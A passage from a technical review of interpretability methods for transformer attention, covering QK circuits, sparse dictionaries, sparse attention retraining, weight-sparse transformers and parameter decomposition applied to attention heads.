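Softmax competition can also create an order of preference, in which a head attends to one token mainly when a higher-scoring one is absent. Suppose token A scores 10, token B scores 5 and twenty other positions score 0. B's score stays the same whether or not A is in the text, but B gets less than 1% of the attention when A is present and 88% when it is not. The heads in Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model use this kind of preference to carry information. Luger and colleagues want to know how often it occurs in real models, but so far they have studied only one pair of positions at a time, which cannot reveal it.

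Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position. They do not yet have an automatic way to find the inhibiting interactions that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead calculates the score between every pair of dictionary features from the weights alone, then applies softmax across all the key features for each query feature. This shows which key features a head would attend to most. But the softmax simulates competition as if every feature in the dictionary had its own position, whereas in real text a head distributes its attention over a limited number of positions with several features at each.

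Distance complicates the score itself. In models with rotary position embeddings it becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j$$

again leaving out $\sqrt{d_k}$, where the matrix $R_{i-j}$ depends on how far apart the positions are. Two features may then raise the score when they are close together and lower it when they are further apart. Even the key-side bias, which made no difference in the "Harry" example, can favour some distances over others. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate interactions at each distance separately for the weight components in their small model, and find that some change strongly with distance while others barely change. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, an informal post, instead aims to keep one fixed matrix at the core of the calculation when a model has biases or rotary embeddings.

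The "Aunt Sally" explanation doesn't account for distance. If a text mentioned several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but a rule that only matches first names with titles would apply equally to all of them. Kamath and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Learning which pairs matter

In another informal post, *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns, so as to leave out information that the attention layer never uses. One dictionary predicts the queries of all heads in a layer from the residual stream, and another predicts the keys. Training mainly aims to match the patterns after the softmax, so the dictionaries can ignore differences between scores that are too low to matter. Additional loss terms keep the predicted queries and keys close to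 the original ones. Otherwise, the dictionaries could rotate all the queries and keys in the same way without changing any score.

The decoders of the two dictionaries determine how much query feature $f$ and key feature $g$ would add to the score in head $h$. Wynroe and Sharkey collect these numbers in a table $M_{fgh}$ and learn a mask $m_{fgh}$ that removes unnecessary entries. Apart from a bias term, the score becomes

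$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} q_{f,i}\; m_{fgh}\, M_{fgh}\; k_{g,j}$$

where $q_{f,i}$ and $k_{g,j}$ are the feature strengths. Training compares the resulting pattern with the original and penalises entries that the mask keeps.

They applied this to three layers of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features per layer. With 12 heads, each table has about 69 million entries, of which the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000, or less than 0.1%. The reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance, measured against removing the patterns entirely. This is a fairly easy test, because removing the patterns harms performance less than removing other parts of the model.

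The reduction is also smaller than it sounds, because 80–95% of the features in both dictionaries were dead. That leaves 120 to 480 live features on each side, and only pairs of live features can affect the score. Across 12 heads, these pairs account for about 173,000 to 2.8 million entries, so the mask kept roughly 1% to 30% of the entries that could have mattered. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that QK circuits may really use few features, but they also suspect that they trained the dictionaries poorly. Many features and pairs remained hard to interpret.

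In layer 10, one pair was the most active for both a name mover head and a head that suppresses names already predicted. Both heads attend to names for the same reason but have opposite effects on the output. Other query features, including one active on titles, also lead heads to attend to names, and the name mover responds more strongly to some of them than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that moving names may be several tasks distributed among heads, which could explain why the model has so many name movers that seem redundant. They also point out that the table shows which pairs affect only one head and which affect several, but they have not used it to test for superposition.

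### QK diagonalisation

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the pairs without a mask. In their method, QK diagonalisation, one encoder turns a head's query vectors into query features and another turns its key vectors into key features. Query feature 1 can interact only with key feature 1, query feature 2 only with key feature 2, and so on. For a rank-one version, with $u_m$ and $v_m$ for the strengths of the $m$-th query and key features, the score is

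$$s_{ij} = \sum_m u_m(q_i)\, v_m(k_j)$$

Training compares the attention pattern after the softmax with the original head's pattern, and penalises the number of active features. The ordinary dot product of a query and a key is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in each vector, so the method is useful only if it needs far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ active features.

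The researchers could not find a rank-one version that did so while matching the patterns well, which they took to mean a normalised error of about 0.25 or less. Almost every version relied almost entirely on roughly 1,000 induction features, however many features the dictionary contained. Many were easy to understand and matched more than repeated tokens. For example, some matched surnames, others syllables beginning with C or K, and others words for directions.

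The remaining features contributed almost nothing. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on one head, most of these features were dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer and let features write to several heads, many stayed active but cancelled out, half adding to the scores and half subtracting from them. The researchers found this puzzling because the extra features increased L0 without reducing the error.

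They suspected that the problem was rank-one features, though it could also have been poor training. So they moved to encoders that produce a short vector for each feature instead of a single number, which lets one feature compare several dimensions at once. They had only begun to try this when they wrote their April 2025 note. He et al. had difficulty shrinking the QK circuits of Lorsa heads, which is consistent with this suspicion.

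### How many pairs one head can check

If all features were perpendicular, a head could check for at most about $d_{\text{head}}$ unrelated pairs without error, because $W_{QK}$ has at most that many independent directions. In GPT-2 Small, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64. A head can check for far more pairs if some interference is acceptable.

To see this, suppose the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, let $r = d_{\text{head}}$, and give every feature a random direction of length one. Add up one rank-one matrix $d_f d_g^\top$ for each of $B$ pairs that the head should detect. This sum may have a rank far above $r$, so project the key side onto $r$ random dimensions and multiply by $d/r$ to restore its scale. If one feature is active at each position, the calculation goes as follows:

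1. If the two active features form one of the chosen pairs, its matrix contributes about 1 to the score.
2. If they are unrelated to a given pair, the query side matches by chance to the extent of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the key side to the extent of about $1/\sqrt{r}$. That pair contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{dr}$, which may be positive or negative.
3. The errors from $B$ pairs partly cancel, so together they have a typical size of $\sqrt{B/(dr)}$.

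The signal stays above the noise as long as $B$ is well below $dr$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one head can therefore check about $d \times d_{\text{head}}$ pairs, provided no feature belongs to too many of them. In GPT-2 Small that is 768 × 64, or about 49,000. With 2,000 pairs, the typical error would be about 0.2.

Sparsity is essential here too. If 15 features are active at each position, the noise grows by a factor of about 15. The head could then check only about 220 unrelated pairs while keeping the typical error below 1. Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries had 14 to 20 active features at a time, and their masks kept an average of 2,000 to 4,000 entries per head. If those entries reflect what the heads compute, many of the pairs are probably related.

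Related pairs of features can share dimensions. For example, a head that matches any feature with itself could use a single projection onto 64 dimensions, without a separate rule for each feature. With one feature active at each position, a true match scores about 1, and a false match scores about 0 with a typical error of about 0.125. Induction needs this kind of comparison. Although it can be described as one rule, a dictionary of rank-one features needs a separate feature for each token or topic, which may be why Jermyn and colleagues found so many induction features.

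Interference is a second reason rank-one features may fall short. In the calculation above, each of the $B$ pairs adds a small error to every score. A sparse description that includes only the pairs actually present omits these errors, so it cannot match the original scores exactly. But the calculation shows what a head could do, and trained heads may not come close to the limit. Luger and colleagues also only suspect that a sum of rank-one heads cannot approximate every real head well.

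### Finding the relevant dimensions without a dictionary

Several recent methods look for the relevant dimensions in the QK circuit itself. Singular value decomposition splits $W_{QK}$ into at most $d_{\text{head}}$ rank-one terms, each pairing a query direction with a key direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines how many of these terms are needed to explain a head's attention. In a toy model with known features, a few terms were enough only when at least one relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia, on a task that requires choosing the right name, attention generally became concentrated in fewer terms during training.

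Singular vectors describe a head compactly without a learned dictionary, but a head has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ of them on each of the query and key sides, and those on the same side are perpendicular to one another. If a head's attention depends on thousands of feature pairs, many pairs must share singular vectors, and separating them would again require a larger set of features.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which looks in low-dimensional subspaces for signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It extracts a circuit from a single run of the model, without using a replacement model or altering activations. It therefore avoids the reconstruction errors that stopped Kamath and colleagues from tracing the "correct answer" feature further. However, a signal found on one prompt still has to be interpreted and compared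 with signals from other prompts.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also allow each component to have more than one dimension. They divide the space that queries and keys share into low-rank parts, and a score is high when query and key features align within one of these parts. In large language models, they found interpretable parts for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together. A category with several members can then occupy one small subspace, whereas a rank-one dictionary would have to split it into separate pairs.

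## Changing the model, or splitting its weights, to separate attention units

With the methods so far, researchers look for a better description of a model's attention layers without changing the model. They can also retrain a model to simplify its attention, or split its weight matrices into parts that can cross head boundaries. Researchers usually retrain for sparsity, but a model can have sparse attention patterns without having separate attention units.

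In the constructed example, head A handles brackets, and heads A and B both carry the name "Potter". On a text whose only pattern is a repeated "Harry", each head needs one link, from the second "Harry" to "Potter". On a text with only a pair of brackets, head A again needs one link. These patterns could hardly be sparser, yet the heads still share the name unit, and head A still handles both brackets and the name. Sparser patterns could even leave more room for superposition, since two heads could serve five units in the toy model only because different units rarely linked the same positions.

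### Training attention to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained two existing language models to use as few links between positions as possible. They added a gate to every link in every head. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A dot product of 3 opens it 95% of the time, and a dot product of −3 only 5% of the time. With $G_{ij} = 1$ for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, the head's output becomes

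$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The softmax comes before the gate, so closing one link does not strengthen the others. An ordinary head must attend to something, but a gated head can close all its gates and move no information.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates across all heads and layers, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the model's loss:

$$\min \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

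Training puts more and more weight on closing gates while the loss stays below the limit, and shifts weight back towards prediction when the loss rises above it.

| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | all weights | small low-rank additions to the weights |
| Length of texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

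Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit, so their loss rose slightly, and OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. The two percentages are less similar than they look because the texts differ in length. If they are shares of all the links a head could use, a head in GPT-2 Small keeps about one link for every 14 positions, while one in OLMo-7B keeps about one per position.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the heads behind particular behaviours. They replaced each head's output in turn and ranked the heads by how much this changed the model's preference for the correct token. They kept the top-ranked heads, froze the rest, and counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the preference. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 Small needed 61 of its 144 heads and the retrained model needed 9. On other tasks, including the indirect-object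 task, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

These counts include every step of a task in every layer, so they do not show how many heads share one unit. Attribution graphs come closer to showing this. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 Small and calculated how much each head contributed to each connection between features. In the retrained model, 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of a connection. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the connection from the features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. All five read from the same position and write to the last one in parallel.

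Retraining therefore reduced the sharing of connections between heads but did not end it. The objective favours this reduction because moving a unit from five heads into one cuts the open gates it needs from five to one. Five heads may have remained because no single head could carry all the information, or because each does something slightly different. The study does not test either explanation.

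But the objective does not discourage a head from serving several units. A bracket link and a name link count as two links whether they belong to one head or to two. If two units link the same pair of positions, combining them in one head reduces the count from two links to one. A gate also opens or closes for everything the head carries. In the five-unit model, a gate that lets unit 1's information through would also let through the traces of units 2 and 5.

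One way to test whether the retrained heads perform fewer functions is to examine each head's behaviour on ordinary text. Another is to train multi-token transcoders on the original and retrained models, with and without restricting each feature to one head. If retraining separates units, the restriction should worsen the transcoders' performance less on the retrained model. Draye and colleagues report neither test.

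### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained new models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

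Gao and colleagues use small heads, usually with 16 dimensions. A typical model with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions therefore has room for 128 heads per layer. They cite anecdotal evidence that small heads are more likely to have a single meaning. We would expect this if units share heads because heads are scarce, but smaller heads can also carry less information.

Some of the attention circuits are simple enough to describe completely. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer writes one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its kind. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so the last token attends to the quotation mark and copies its kind. The head needs one query-key dimension and one value dimension for this,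 so its part in the task is very close to a single attention unit.

Another task requires the model to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Given `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the "set()" token. When the name appears again, a head in a later layer matches it with this copy and retrieves the type. This resembles induction, where an earlier head also prepares the keys for a later one.

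The third circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal for opening brackets. A second head compares the result with a threshold to decide whether to close one list or two. Because averaging over more tokens lowers the signal, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

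Across 20 such tasks, the smallest sufficient circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. However, weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero also lowers capability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

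A circuit for one task does not show what else its heads do. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine. Only some parts keep the same meaning across all the training data. Gao and colleagues still find concepts spread over several neurons or channels that also do other work, particularly on harder tasks, though this happens less than in ordinary models. They merged a few apparently redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand, and they warn that this can hide superposition.

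Sparse weights can also separate the channels inside a head without separating the units that use them. Suppose one head has a query-key channel and a value channel for quotation marks, and another pair for brackets. Both query-key channels contribute to the same attention score, and the resulting weight multiplies both values. Researchers would need to survey whole heads over ordinary text to show that units have separated, which Gao and colleagues did not do.

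*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretable weight does not necessarily belong to a single unit.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its residual stream and the dense model's. When they changed the signal for the kind of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the wrong mark. This preliminary result suggests that the two models represent this information in corresponding ways. It does not show which heads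 of the dense model move the information, because the maps connect residual streams rather than heads.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of components. According to Goodfire, an interpretability research company, the components must add up to the original weights, any given input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input. Goodfire found that it was too sensitive to its settings and took too much compute to use on larger models.

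Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tests components by weakening or removing them at random. Doing this to components that aren't needed for a given input should leave the output unchanged. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so the number of dimensions does not limit how many mechanisms it can describe.

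Parameter decomposition can find a unit spread across several heads because it treats the weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix. A value component, for instance, reads one direction of the residual stream and can write into the value vector of every head. In the constructed example, the component for unit 3 would read "Potter" and write into both head A and head B, while the component for unit 1 would read the kind of bracket and write only into head A. Dividing the weights by head would split unit 3 in two and mix one half with unit 1. Parameter decomposition can keep the two halves together because both are needed on the same texts.

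Early tests on attention could not show this. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer model that performs induction on artificial sequences. The model has only one head per layer, so no unit can spread over several heads in a layer. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's. With so little data, components that aren't needed to process those sentences can take on computations that the original model never performed.

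*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed GPT-2 Small and examined head 5 in layer 5, one of two known induction heads in that layer. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the head attends from the second "John" to "went". A query component for names and a key component for tokens after a name contributed most to this attention, and editing them removed it. The head also performs induction on random tokens, so these two components can explain only part of what it does. The test does not show whether the same components act in other heads.

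### One rule in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a more direct test on a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They extended the stochastic method with an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage.

Each query component $c$ reads a direction $p_c$ and writes a vector $u_c^h$ in every head $h$. Each key component $m$ reads a direction $r_m$ and writes $t_m^h$. Leaving out $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score in head $h$ is

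$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,m} (p_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_{i-j}\, t_m^h\big)\,(r_m \cdot x_j)$$

where $R_{i-j}$ again accounts for distance. The first and last factors are the same in all heads, so one pair of components can apply the same rule in several heads at different strengths. In the layer they studied most closely, the second, 15 query and 48 key components were in use. That makes 720 possible pairs for all six heads.

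No query or key component was confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only weak evidence, since a component could have weights in a head without doing anything useful there. They therefore looked at what particular pairs do, numbering the heads from 0 to 5:

| Query component responds to | Key component responds to | Where the pair acts |
|---|---|---|
| almost every token | almost every token | most heads, at short distances, strongest in head 1 |
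| almost every token | punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | almost all heads, at different distances |
| verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "it" | mainly head 3, slightly in head 5 |
| verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "there", "here" and "it" | mainly head 3, slightly in head 5 |

The first two pairs use the same query component. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. Head 1 looks like a typical previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and it also takes part in the second behaviour. The layer thus has both signs that He and colleagues expect: behaviours spread across heads, and a head with several behaviours.

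The heads that attend to recent tokens do not seem to carry the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that these heads read, and found that they overlap about as much as random matrices do, or slightly less. They suggest that using several heads lets the layer read more information than one head could. The heads would then be applying one rule to several kinds of content, and it is unclear whether to count that as one attention unit or several.

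For example, when the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", a value component in the last layer carries the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost". The query and key components involved are active on almost every token. Here the attention rule does not depend on the information carried, although the definition of an attention unit assumes that it does.

Like an autoencoder trained on attention outputs, the method could also merge separate rules, for instance if two heads use the same direction to attend to recent tokens for unrelated reasons. Removing the shared query component from one head at a time could show whether its parts have different effects, but Bushnaq and colleagues report only removing it from all heads at once.

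### How far the components can be trusted

The "princess" example also shows that a small circuit can be misleading. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest components that could predict "her" with all others removed, they found six. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. When an adversary could leave some of the other components partly active, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand such changes needed 150 components, and its probability still fell to 0.443.

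They expect the same problem wherever researchers search for small circuits without an adversary. Draye and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also searched this way, freezing everything outside the circuit. Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits severely damages performance, but this does not test what happens when other parts of the model are only partly active. The smaller circuits may therefore leave out heads that normally help suppress wrong answers.

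The full decomposition is not completely robust either. The loss is 2.72 with all components active, compared with 2.71 for the original model, and rises to 2.94 with only the components marked as needed. Removing supposedly unneeded components chosen by a short adversarial search changes the model's predictions moderately, but a longer search finds combinations whose removal changes them drastically.

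Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to have found attention superposition, and they have not counted the layer's computations. Their method is better suited to counting than most dictionaries, because the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available from half to four times the usual number. But a complete attention unit needs query, key, value and output components, and their procedure can only group components that are active at the same position. An induction unit's query and key components may never be active at the same position, so the procedure would not group them.

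Superposition could cause some of the failures under adversarial removal. Suppose the method found one component for the content of each unit in the five-unit model. With only unit 1 active, removing the component for unit 2 would change one entry of the output from 0.31 to 0, so the component would be partly needed even when its unit is inactive. In the model with two units and two heads, the same removal would change nothing, because the composition is exact. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks in general. They note that an adversary can exploit interference from unused circuits, so demanding complete robustness would exclude some valid decompositions.

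None of these tests on attention used a model built to have more attention units than heads. Applying parameter decomposition to both toy models would show whether it can distinguish superposition from exact composition.
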